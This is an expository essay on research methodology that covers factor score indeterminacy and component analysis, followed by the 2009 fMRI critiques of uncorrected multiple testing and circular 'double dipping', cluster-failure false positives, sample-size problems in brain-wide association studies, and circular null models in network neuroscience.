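### Giving up hidden factors

Component analysis avoids the indeterminacy of factor scores by not assuming a hidden factor. A component is a weighted sum of the observed tests, so anyone with the test scores and the weights can calculate it. For four tests that all correlate 0.36, the first principal component is the total score, rescaled, and it accounts for 52% of the variance.

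The drawback of components is that they cannot fully explain the correlations among the tests, since no weighted sum of the tests can be a common factor, as Johnson proved. Researchers who switch to components should therefore stop claiming to have found a hidden cause.

*A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* (Heene, 2008) criticises psychologists who identified g with the first principal component and then cited the component as evidence that g exists. Every set of tests has a first principal component, because it is the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance. Even if four tests correlated only 0.01 with one another, it would account for about 26% of their variance. Spearman's original claim that a single factor explained the correlations between tests could be tested, and Heene argues that it failed. Once researchers analysed larger sets of tests, one factor no longer explained the correlations,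 and Spearman had to add others for narrower groups of abilities.

Heene also rejects the argument that two first components must be the same thing if their weights match. If two sets of tests have identical correlations within each set and none between them, their first components will have exactly the same weights but will not correlate at all.

The choice between factors and components stayed controversial. Steiger describes a 1990 journal issue that contained an article on the question, ten commentaries and a reply. In 1994 he judged that the debate was far from settled. Defenders of components said that researchers at least know what a component is made of. Defenders of factors objected that components change with the set of tests. The two methods usually gave similar loadings, so a researcher could change methods and interpret the results as before.

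### Specifying the loadings in advance

In 1969 Karl Jöreskog published a general method for confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers specify part of the model beforehand, usually by setting some loadings to zero, instead of rotating the factors after seeing the results. They then estimate the remaining values and test whether the model fits the data.

A researcher could set the verbal tests' loadings on the spatial factor to zero, along with the spatial tests' loadings on the verbal factor. This rules out the 45-degree rotation, which has no zero loadings. It also makes the risky prediction that, if the two factors are uncorrelated, no verbal test should correlate with any spatial test.

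A good fit still does not show that the zeros were correct. Someone who believed in a general ability could specify equal loadings on G, and loadings on H that were equal in size but opposite in sign for the two kinds of test, and that model would fit just as well. Confirmatory analysis can reject many wrong models, but it can't choose between models that imply the same correlations.

Even deciding whether a model fits is not straightforward. Steiger notes that the usual test is for perfect fit, which models almost never have, so the test will reject nearly any model if the sample is large enough. With a small sample, poor models will pass. Steiger and Lind had proposed in 1980 that researchers instead estimate how bad the fit is, with a confidence interval. For a classic set of 24 psychological tests taken by 145 people, the test of perfect fit requires seven factors, but four are adequate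 by Steiger's measure.

Researchers could also use the confirmatory method in an exploratory way. In 1978 Jöreskog ran an exploratory analysis of the same 24 tests, removed the loadings that were less than two standard errors from zero, and fitted the result as a confirmatory model. The fit was about as good as before. But he had already used the data to help choose the model, which is the circularity described earlier, and Steiger objects that Jöreskog seems not to have seriously considered the effects of this selection.

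Confirmatory analysis does nothing for factor scores, which are indeterminate even when the loadings are known.

### Looking beyond the correlations

Construct validation uses evidence from outside the test battery. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that when no single outcome defines a trait, researchers should set out a network of predictions about it and test them. For example, a spatial ability should help people learn an unfamiliar route and might improve with practice at reading maps. If some brain injuries reduced spatial scores but not verbal scores, that would favour separate abilities over a general ability combined with a leaning towards spatial or verbal tasks. The original correlations could not favour either account.

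In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a more specific check, recommending that researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Suppose researchers measure verbal and spatial ability with both written tests and teachers' ratings. If the two measures of verbal ability correlate only 0.3, while the written verbal and spatial tests correlate 0.6, the written tests probably reflect skill at taking written tests more than they reflect two different abilities.

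This response is the most likely to show that a factor corresponds to something real, but the scores remain indeterminate. Peter Schönemann and Steiger examined this problem in 1978. In the earlier example, four tests each have a loading of 0.6 on a single factor. If school grades correlate 0.3 with each test, how strongly do grades correlate with the factor?

The part of the factor that the tests predict contributes 0.35 to the factor's correlation with grades. The arbitrary part may be related to the part of the grades that the tests do not predict, and it can add or subtract up to 0.50. The correlation between grades and the factor could therefore be anything from −0.16 to 0.85.

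Treating grades as a fifth test of the same factor gives a single correlation, 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. But this assumes that the factor is unrelated to everything else that affects grades, such as effort or help at home, which is false for some versions of the factor. An outside measure can narrow the possibilities only if a researcher can defend an assumption about how that measure relates to the factor.

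### What users did

By 1994 several programs offered confirmatory analysis, and Steiger reports that one let users specify even a large model in a minute or two. Exploratory software had hardly changed in 15 years, apart from better graphics. Steiger thought the available software largely determined what researchers did.

The habits of exploratory users seem to support this. In 2005 Anna Costello and Jason Osborne reported that a search of two years of psychological research had found more than 1,700 studies using some form of exploratory factor analysis. Well over half used principal components with Varimax rotation, a common default in statistical packages. Component scores are determinate, so most of these researchers had technically avoided the problem that Wilson raised. The count does not show whether they still interpreted their components as hidden causes, but Heene's complaint three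 years later suggests that some did.

Varimax still comes with the basic installation of R, a widely used statistical language, and Rohe and Zeng say it is so popular that researchers often don't cite it. Their theorem came more than 60 years after Kaiser's paper, so most users had adopted the rotation without knowing when it would work.

Factor scores received the least attention. Johnson reports that researchers and their software routinely ignore the uncertainty about which of the equally valid factors a study has found, which is deeper than ordinary sampling error. This uncertainty would be easy to report, because researchers who know the loadings can calculate the lowest possible correlation between two versions of a factor in one line of arithmetic. Yet in 2023, almost a century after the Harvard dinner, Waller still titled a paper *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*.

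## What did the 2009 critiques of brain imaging show?

In 2009, critics of brain imaging argued that researchers were searching huge numbers of noisy measurements for the most impressive ones, then reporting those as if they had not searched. Their concern was noise, whereas factor scores would be indeterminate even if researchers knew every correlation exactly.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, 1 to 5 millimetres across, and records a signal from each every two or three seconds. One image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels. Participants usually alternate between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns, and researchers calculate how much each voxel's signal differs between the tasks. To study personality, they can check whether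 this difference correlates with a trait, such as anxiety, across participants. They often don't know where in the brain to expect a correlation, so they test every voxel.

### Ten voxels from nothing

Suppose researchers scan 16 people and test 10,000 voxels for a correlation with anxiety, but none has any real relationship with it. They accept a voxel if chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001). With 16 people, the correlation must be at least 0.74, positive or negative. About 10 voxels will pass, roughly five in each direction.

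The five positive voxels will have an average correlation with anxiety of about 0.78. If the researchers average the activity of the five voxels first and then correlate it with anxiety, they will get about 0.94, because averaging cancels some of the noise that differs between the voxels but keeps the part that happened to match the anxiety scores. A plot of the 16 people would show a convincing line. But if the researchers scanned 16 new people and measured the same five voxels, the average correlation would be about zero.

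The researchers could make two mistakes here. The first is to conclude that these voxels are related to anxiety, and a stricter threshold protects against that. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. A voxel would then need a correlation of about 0.89 to pass, and usually none would.

The other mistake is to take the observed correlation as the true one, and a stricter threshold makes this mistake worse. Suppose a voxel has a true correlation of 0.5 with anxiety. It can pass the corrected threshold only if chance raises its observed correlation to 0.89 or more. The researchers would be right that the voxel is related to anxiety, but they would greatly overestimate the strength of the relationship.

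### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed that brain imaging can produce false positives when researchers don't correct for multiple tests. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. At p < 0.001 with no correction, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity seemed to respond to the photographs, as did a smaller area in its spinal column. The researchers found no significant activity with either of two standard corrections, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

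The dead salmon that Bennett and colleagues first presented on a conference poster in 2009 was a null control. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance if the tests were independent. All the major software packages already offered corrections for this. Yet in five journals they checked, 143 of 490 studies (29%) had not used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers did not want to risk losing their results, since a correction also makes real effects harder to detect.

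The false activity in the salmon came from uncorrected multiple testing. The analysis was not circular, because Bennett and colleagues did not go back to the selected voxels to measure how strongly they responded. They draw this distinction themselves, and warn that correcting for multiple tests does not fix circularity. The salmon study is often remembered alongside the critiques of circular analysis, and Méloux and colleagues later took the title of their paper on AI from it.

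### Correlations that were too high

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) was mainly about circularity. It had already circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". It began with correlations that seemed implausibly high. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. Another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a region's response to angry speech.

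Noise in either measure should keep correlations lower than this. A measure's reliability is how closely its results agree when researchers repeat it, and on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality measures seldom have a reliability above 0.8, or fMRI measures above 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74. (It is a coincidence that this is also the threshold in the example above.)

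Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, replied that this ceiling applies to the whole population, while correlations in small samples vary widely. They argued that with 25 people, an observed correlation of 0.9 is consistent with a true one of 0.7. Their margin of error was rough, and a more exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.96, which excludes 0.7. But they also pointed out that the published correlations were often the highest of a very large number, which makes values above the ceiling much less surprising. Vul and colleagues had reached a similar explanation by asking researchers how they chose their voxels.

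Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI papers on topics such as jealousy, altruism and grief, and found 55 that reported correlations between brain activity and a trait. The methods sections were often too brief to show how the researchers had calculated these correlations, so Vul and colleagues emailed them a short questionnaire. Researchers replied for 53 of the papers. In 28 of those papers, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then used the same data to report the strength of that correlation. Some had reported the correlation for the single best voxel, and others the average for all the voxels that passed a threshold.

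Vul and colleagues illustrated the problem with a set of stocks whose daily changes in value correlated −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska. They got this correlation by checking 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days and averaging the best matches.

Most of the implausible results came from papers that used this method. *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009) reports that these papers produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74. That fits the explanation given by Vul, Harris and colleagues, but it can't show how large any particular correlation would have been without the selection.

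### Real effects, inflated sizes

Nichols and Poline objected that the stock market example and a similar simulation contained only noise. If researchers had properly corrected for multiple tests, most or all of the voxels they reported would be truly related to the trait. In their reply, Vul and colleagues agreed that most of the studies had used appropriate corrections, and said that their simulation might have given the wrong impression.

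Vul and colleagues did, however, find several papers that accepted any cluster of at least 10 neighbouring voxels that each reached p < 0.005. One of these papers put the chance of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel, a figure that seems to have come from misreading simulations of a single flat slice of the brain. When Vul and colleagues simulated a whole three-dimensional scan of pure noise, almost every run produced a cluster that passed. The minimum cluster size should have been 41 voxels.

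Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the rest of the literature on different grounds. They argued that researchers had inferred only that a region was related to a trait, and had reported the correlation just to describe the data. If so, an inflated correlation would do little harm. But Vul and colleagues went back to the papers and found researchers treating the size of the correlations as important. One team had written that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variation in people's accuracy at sensing their own bodies, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire. The comparison was unfair because the team had selected the brain region for its high correlation but had not selected the questionnaire that way.

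Selection can also create a false difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in another region correlated 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel for its high correlation in men and the other region for its high correlation in women. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same pattern. The circular analysis therefore affected the study's main conclusion, that jealousy works differently in men and women, as well as the size of the correlations.

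Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. Suppose researchers choose 10 brain regions in advance, using only anatomy, and each has a true correlation of 0.4 with some trait. They test 20 people at p < 0.005, which corrects for the 10 tests. Only 13% of the regions will reach significance, and their average correlation will be 0.69, far above the true 0.4, even though the researchers didn't use the data to choose the 10 regions.

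The three studies that Vul and colleagues discussed first had between 13 and 16 participants. According to slides on the controversy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with so few people, a correlation must be above about 0.5 to reach p < 0.05 even in a single test. Yarkoni also describes two studies by the same group. The first, with 14 people, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and the second, with 53 people, found a correlation of −0.28.

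Selection still occurs in Yarkoni's example, because researchers pay attention only to the significant results. If they reported all 10 regions, the average would be about right. New data would therefore give an unbiased estimate only if researchers reported the result whether or not it was significant. Vul and colleagues accepted that sample size mattered. In their survey, the studies with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, and none had more than 16.

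When they replied to their critics, Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis that had measured the inflation directly. A correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when the researchers used separate scans to select the voxels and to measure them, so the share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%. One case is weak evidence of how large the inflation typically is.

### Double dipping in other kinds of study

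Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that the problem went beyond correlations with personality. Their first demonstration used real scans of people looking at pictures of objects. Participants judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers asked whether activity in part of the brain revealed the task and the category of object.

They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. Then they trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the category with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. Because they had selected the voxels before splitting the data, the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two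 halves.

When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the earlier result was an artefact of the circular analysis. Accuracy for the category fell only to about 75% and was still significant, so that finding was real but had been exaggerated.

Their second demonstration simulated a brain with a region that really was active. Its 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They searched for the region by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B in those voxels. This comparison should have been significant at p < 0.05 in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A,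 so the region seemed to respond more to A than to B. They had properly corrected the search for multiple tests, but this did not prevent the bias.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 (15%) did not give enough detail to tell whether their analyses were circular. The survey counted a paper even if its main claim didn't depend on the circular analysis, and it could not measure how large the distortions were, so the 42% is not the share of papers that were wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues still worried about the incentives, because circularity, which they called "the error that beautifies results", makes a paper more attractive to journals.

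### The proposed policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed that researchers first ask whether they need to select data at all, since they can often map the whole brain and correct for multiple tests instead. If they do want to examine one region, they should show that their way of choosing it can't bias the result, for example because it relies on anatomy alone. If they can't show this, they should use separate data for selection and measurement, such as odd and even runs. Cross-validation lets them repeat this with different splits and use nearly all the data, but they have to select the voxels again for each split.

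This mistake is easy to make because the way voxels are selected can bias a test that seems unrelated to it. Suppose researchers select voxels that respond strongly to A and B combined, and then test whether they respond more to A than to B. If the experiment included fewer trials of B, the average response to B will be noisier, and the selected voxels will tend to be ones in which noise raised it. The comparison will then be biased towards B.

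Splitting each person's scans also does not guarantee that a result applies to other people. Even if anxiety and activity in some voxel are unrelated in the wider population, a study's 16 participants might by chance include several anxious people whose brains really are unusually active there. Both halves of the scans would then show a correlation. Nichols raised this problem in the 2010 exchange that Kriegeskorte and colleagues published, and all five contributors agreed that conclusions about a population require data from different people. Vul and colleagues had recommended splitting each person's scans, but acknowledged in their reply that this might not be enough.

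### Was "circular" the right word?

Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, called the fault a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Yarkoni made a similar point in a blog post, *fourteen questions about selection bias, circularity, nonindependence, etc*. The word "circular" suggests that the second analysis adds nothing to the first, which Yarkoni thought was rare. Usually it adds some information, but selection has biased it. The classifier's accuracy for the object category, for example, was inflated but still informative. Even so, Yarkoni suspected that most of the inflated effect sizes were inflated by a lot.

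The five specialists in the 2010 exchange agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. Vul guessed that between a third and a half of published fMRI papers contained a slight distortion. Nichols thought that circularity caused very few false positives, and that uncorrected multiple testing was still causing many. None of the five thought circular estimates were useful measures of an effect's size, but they disagreed about whether researchers should ever publish them. Nichols would allow publication with a clear label, partly because a plot can reveal that one unusual participant produced a result. Vul thought such a plot was no more helpful than a hand-drawn picture, and more misleading because it looks like evidence.

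## What did brain imaging adopt, and did the errors stop?

Brain imaging researchers have largely stopped publishing results without correcting for multiple tests. It is harder to say whether they have stopped double dipping, because nobody seems to have repeated the count of circular analyses that Kriegeskorte and colleagues made for 2008. Independent data would prevent the error, but they are hard to obtain in a field where a typical study scans about two dozen people. Later critics found faults that independent data would not have fixed.

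### Why researchers listened

*Double dipping revisited* (Button, 2019), a ten-year retrospective, gives three reasons why the work of Kriegeskorte and colleagues affected the field so strongly. First, they had counted how often the error occurred and found it common even in the most prestigious journals. Second, their worked examples let imaging researchers see the mistake in their own kind of data. The third reason, which Button thinks mattered most, was timing. John Ioannidis had argued in 2005 that most published research findings were false. fMRI was also a young field that had grown from about 350 articles in 1998 to more than 2,600 in 2008, and its researchers had not settled how to analyse their data.

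If Button is right about the timing, it is harder to credit the 2009 papers with the reforms that followed. Many researchers were already worried about unreliable results and might have changed their methods anyway.

### Ways to break the circle

The simplest remedy is to select voxels using half of the participants and measure them in the other half. This reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If activity in a region has a true correlation of 0.5 with anxiety, a single test on 19 people has about a 60% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With nine or ten people, the chance is about 30%.

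*Scanning the horizon* (Poldrack, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that studies in 2015 had a median of 28.5 people if they used a single group, and 19 people per group if they compared groups. Button gives 19 as the average sample for that year, which is a little too low because it leaves out the single-group studies. Most single-group studies were still weak, and the median study could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.75 standard deviations. Poldrack and colleagues also measured real effects in high-quality scans of 186 people. For a gambling task, only 10% of the voxels in the relevant regions had an effect above 0.5 standard deviations.

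Cross-validation repeats the split in different ways, so it wastes less data. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, tested it on models that predict people's characteristics from brain scans. They shuffled people's scores to remove any real relationship to the scans. When they evaluated their models on the same people they had used for training, the predictions still correlated about 0.5 with the shuffled scores. With cross-validation, the correlation averaged about zero. But cross-validated estimates still vary widely in small samples, so journals that prefer impressive results will go on publishing inflated ones.

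Researchers can also keep everyone in the main analysis and choose the region another way, for example with a functional localiser, a separate scan used only to find the region. To study how a face-sensitive region responds to anger, they could first locate it by comparing responses to faces and houses, then measure its response to angry and calm faces in new scans. The extra scanning costs money, the two tasks might not engage the same processes, and a short localiser scan can be too noisy to find the right voxels.

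Researchers can choose a region from an anatomical atlas without extra scanning. Button notes that this works well for small, clearly defined structures such as the amygdala, but less well for large ones such as the medial prefrontal cortex, where averaging over the whole structure could hide a response in one part.

A localiser or an atlas prevents circularity only if researchers commit to it before they see the results. Poldrack and colleagues warn that someone who has already noticed activity in a region can always find earlier papers to justify choosing it. The choice looks independent, but the analysis is still circular. They call this SHARKing, for "selecting hypothesized areas after results are known", and recommend that researchers restrict an analysis to chosen regions only if they have preregistered those regions.

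Preregistration requires little except planning time, but a vague plan leaves the choice of analysis open. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* covers 62 studies in which patients tried to control their brain activity while watching a live measure of it. Researchers had preregistered ten of the studies, but none of the ten included a detailed plan for the statistical analysis.

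Reporting checklists make circular analysis easier to spot, though they do not prevent it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had been unable to classify about one in seven of the papers they read because the methods were unclear. COBIDAS, a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, wrote detailed reporting guidelines in 2015 and 2016. Button calls the resulting checklist formidable, because another researcher would need to know about so many steps in an fMRI analysis.

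With shared data, researchers can choose a region from other people's scans and then test it on all of their own participants, instead of splitting their own sample. By 2019 one archive, NeuroVault, held more than 1,000 public collections of brain maps, and another service held data on more than 50,000 people. Very large cohorts have enough participants for researchers to explore in one part and confirm in another. However, researchers who rely on shared data can study only the tasks that somebody else chose. According to *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines*, these data sets often cover only a limited range of brain functions.

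### What changed in ordinary papers

Some of these practices can be measured in published studies. The first row below comes from *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, and the others come from *Sample size evolution in neuroimaging research* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2020).

| Measure | Earlier papers | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| No reported correction for multiple tests | 41% of 241 (2007–2012) | 4% of 388 (2017) |
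| Median number of participants | 12 (highly cited, 1990–2012) | 23 (2017), 24 (2018) |
| Reported the number of people excluded | 14% (highly cited, 1990–2012) | 49% (2017–2018) |
| Calculated statistical power beforehand | No figure | 9 of 273 (2017–2018) |

The surveys selected their earlier and later papers differently, so the comparisons are rough. But that difference can't easily explain such a large fall in uncorrected results, and the fall is consistent with the dead salmon study's warning against them.

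Sample sizes kept growing after the 2009 critiques, but there is no sign that the critiques made them grow faster. In highly cited experiments, they grew by about 0.74 participants a year up to 2012, and the medians for 2017 and 2018 were close to what that trend predicts. In September 2021, the median study in OpenNeuro, a public archive, still had only 23 participants.

A minority of researchers still defend uncorrected thresholds. In 2009 Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham argued that strict corrections make researchers miss too many real effects. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited this argument, and 152 of them used it to justify their own threshold. Only a fifth of those 152 strictly followed Lieberman and Cunningham's recommendations. One of the recommended rules accepts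 any cluster of ten voxels at p < 0.005. When Vul and colleagues tried this rule on simulated noise, it almost always produced a false result.

Preregistration was rare at first. Button searched the Open Science Framework, a popular registry, and found 102 preregistrations from 2013 to March 2019 that mentioned fMRI, compared with 26,068 fMRI articles published in the same period. Eye-tracking had 328 preregistrations for 5,029 articles, a rate about 16 times higher.

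By 2022 preregistration looked much more common. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a survey in which 57.6% of 283 fMRI researchers had preregistered at least one study. That figure counts researchers rather than studies, and researchers who care about preregistration may have been more likely to answer. *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* also found that preregistrations were rising relative to publications. But only 55% of the surveyed fMRI researchers who had preregistered were willing to do it again for their next study, which suggests that many found it a burden.

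There is little evidence on whether circular analysis has become less common. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a 2020 review of 86 imaging studies of people who had lost language after a stroke, identifies circular choices of region in ten studies. In eight of them, researchers had defined a region using one group and then compared that group with another. The review covers a specialised literature that includes older papers, so it cannot show whether the share has fallen from the 42% found for 2008. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* still listed circular analysis in 2019. Button concluded the same year that the practice persisted but could disappear within a decade if journals and employers rewarded more rigorous methods.

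### Corrections that did not work

Even researchers who corrected for multiple tests could be using a faulty correction. Most fMRI studies look for clusters of active voxels. The software keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, such as p < 0.01, and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. It then estimates the cluster size that noise alone would reach in only 5% of studies.

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked this estimate with a null control. They took scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner and analysed them as if the people had been performing tasks at set times. They ran about three million tests on randomly drawn groups, looking for activity or for differences between groups. Since nobody had performed the tasks, almost any significant cluster had to be false, and about 5% of the analyses should have found one.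 The actual rate was as high as 70% for some settings, according to the summary reprinted in *fMRI clusterf* (Gelman, 2016), a statistician's blog post.

The main problem was that the formulas assumed the correlation in noise between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so noise forms large clusters more often than the formulas predict, especially when the preliminary threshold is lenient. Tests of individual voxels did not have this problem, and neither did permutation tests when comparing two groups. These permutation tests repeatedly shuffle people between the groups to measure how large clusters can get by chance in the actual data.

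Eklund and colleagues had also tested a popular informal rule, p < 0.001 with a cluster of at least ten voxels. An earlier version of their work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reported that with most of the software, 50% to 90% of analyses using that rule found at least one false cluster.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the formulas fail only with a lenient preliminary threshold, and that this was already well known. They were right that the threshold mattered most. Nichols also found p < 0.001 much better than p < 0.01, but reported that its error rate was still almost always above 5%. Many users, however, did not know of the danger. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols breaks down the thresholds in 480 published studies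 by software package. A threshold of 0.01 or more lenient was chosen by 78% of FSL users, whose default was 0.01, and by only 9% of SPM users, whose default was 0.001.

The original paper questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, a number Nichols soon regretted. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and about 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later lowered the 3,500 estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers. Not all of these papers are wrong, since a strong effect could survive a better test. But few researchers had archived their data, so nobody can recheck most of the results.

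The follow-up also addressed the criticism that the imaginary tasks were unrealistic. It used two imaginary tasks, longer rests and a different order for each person, and the false positive rates were just as bad. By then all three major software packages offered permutation tests.

### Seventy teams and one data set

A valid test still leaves researchers with many decisions about how to prepare and analyse the scans. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to a feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that these differences could substantially affect the conclusions.

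This problem arose even though the organisers had chosen the regions and fixed all nine hypotheses before the teams began. Preregistration would have stopped a team from trying several analyses and reporting only the best, but it would not have shown whether another reasonable analysis gave a different answer. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers run several analyses of the same data and report them all.

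That shows the disagreement but doesn't explain it. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) has since provided results from 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people, because the root causes of the variation remain an open question.

### Correlations that need thousands of people

Vul and colleagues had argued that correlations between brain activity and personality were too high to be believed. Thirteen years later, researchers had enough data to estimate how high they should have been. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) combined three cohorts totalling about 50,000 people. Such studies look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or psychiatric symptoms.

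Their main analysis used 3,928 children with especially clean scans. They measured the thickness of the cortex and how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together, then correlated these with 41 traits and other characteristics. Ignoring signs, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that was replicated in separate data was 0.16. The studies that Vul and colleagues criticised had reported correlations of 0.88 and 0.96.

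Task scans sometimes gave higher correlations, but these could be misleading. Among 844 adults, activity during a memory task correlated 0.34 with general cognitive ability. People with higher ability also did better at the task. When Marek and colleagues adjusted for task performance, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Such small effects are hard to detect in small samples. With 25 people, chance could move a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction (a 99% interval), so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions. With fewer than 500 people, a significant result had only about a 5% chance of being significant again in a new sample of the same size, and with almost 2,000 people the chance was still only 25%.

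Correcting for multiple tests made replication even less likely, because correlations that pass a stricter threshold are more likely to be exaggerated. Researchers would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 after correction. Scanning costs roughly $1,000 an hour, so scanning each person for one hour would cost about $9.5 million.

Spisak and colleagues agreed that studies testing one brain measure at a time need large samples, but thought the title's claim was too broad. Researchers can also combine many brain measures to predict a trait. Marek and colleagues had reported that these models looked much better in the original sample than in a new one, but they had calculated the original figures on the people they used to train the models. Cross-validation removed this inflation. Spisak and colleagues then used a different prediction method and got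 replicable results with 75 to 500 people for five of the six characteristics they tried. One of the five was age, which is easier to predict than most psychological traits, and the scans were unusually good, so the lower end may not apply to most studies.

Not all brain imaging studies need to compare people. Researchers can scan the same person in different conditions, or before and after a treatment, which makes stable differences between people matter much less. Marek and colleagues recommend these within-person designs, which often have larger effects and can work with small samples. Spisak and colleagues mention models trained on as few as 20 people that predicted changes in a person's state and also worked in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. A small study of how brains respond to pain may therefore be sound, but a study of the same size would probably fail to find the brain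 basis of anxious personalities.

Larger samples also cannot make a weak relationship useful. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in a trait. Winkler, Pine and Linke (2022) argue that simply adding participants may only make trivial effects statistically significant, and that better measures of brains and behaviour are more likely to help.

### Rediscovering what is already known

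In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Mikail Rubinov argues that neuroscientists still commit a broader kind of circular analysis, even when their data are plentiful and their results replicate. In this "circular analysis of knowledge", researchers present something already known as a new discovery. It happens when they test a new idea only against a weak null model, one that leaves out known facts that could explain the same result.

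Rubinov gives an example from network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a set of regions joined by connections. Researchers already know that some regions form clusters and that some have many more connections than others. Suppose someone proposes that the brain also has a "controllable core", a group of regions that needs relatively little stimulation to become active. In Rubinov's small artificial network, the score for such a core was 3.02. Random networks that preserved each region's number of connections, but not its cluster, had a median score of 2.72, and 95% scored between 2.62 and 2.88. The core's score was above this range, so it looked like a discovery when compared with this null model.

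Rubinov then generated random networks that kept the clusters as well. Their median score was 3.00, with a range of 2.87 to 3.12, so 3.02 was unremarkable. The known clusters and numbers of connections were enough to explain the core.

Splitting the data would not have exposed this mistake, because both halves would have given a score near 3.02 and the core would have beaten the weak null model each time. Preregistration would not have helped either, unless a reviewer had objected to the choice of null model.

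Rubinov evaluated network neuroscience papers from ten journals over five years and found at least one circular analysis in 56% of them. Extrapolated to the whole literature, that rate implies more than 3,000 such papers in a decade. But Rubinov alone judged which papers were circular, and did not assess how many of their main conclusions depended on the problem. Linda Douw, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Mistaking a duck for a skvader*, agrees that it can be hard to tell new findings from old ones with new names. Douw thinks this does harm mainly when researchers believe the new description should replace what they already knew.

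The argument also depends on an accepted account of what is known. If clusters and connection counts can explain a controllable core, the pattern of connections alone does not show which description is more fundamental. Rubinov favours the clusters because independent evidence from evolution and brain development supports them. Rubinov acknowledges that research on vision has no comparable benchmark. A critic there can suspect that a new idea repeats an old one but has no agreed way to test that suspicion.

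## What did the critiques of saliency maps establish, and what did explainability research do next?

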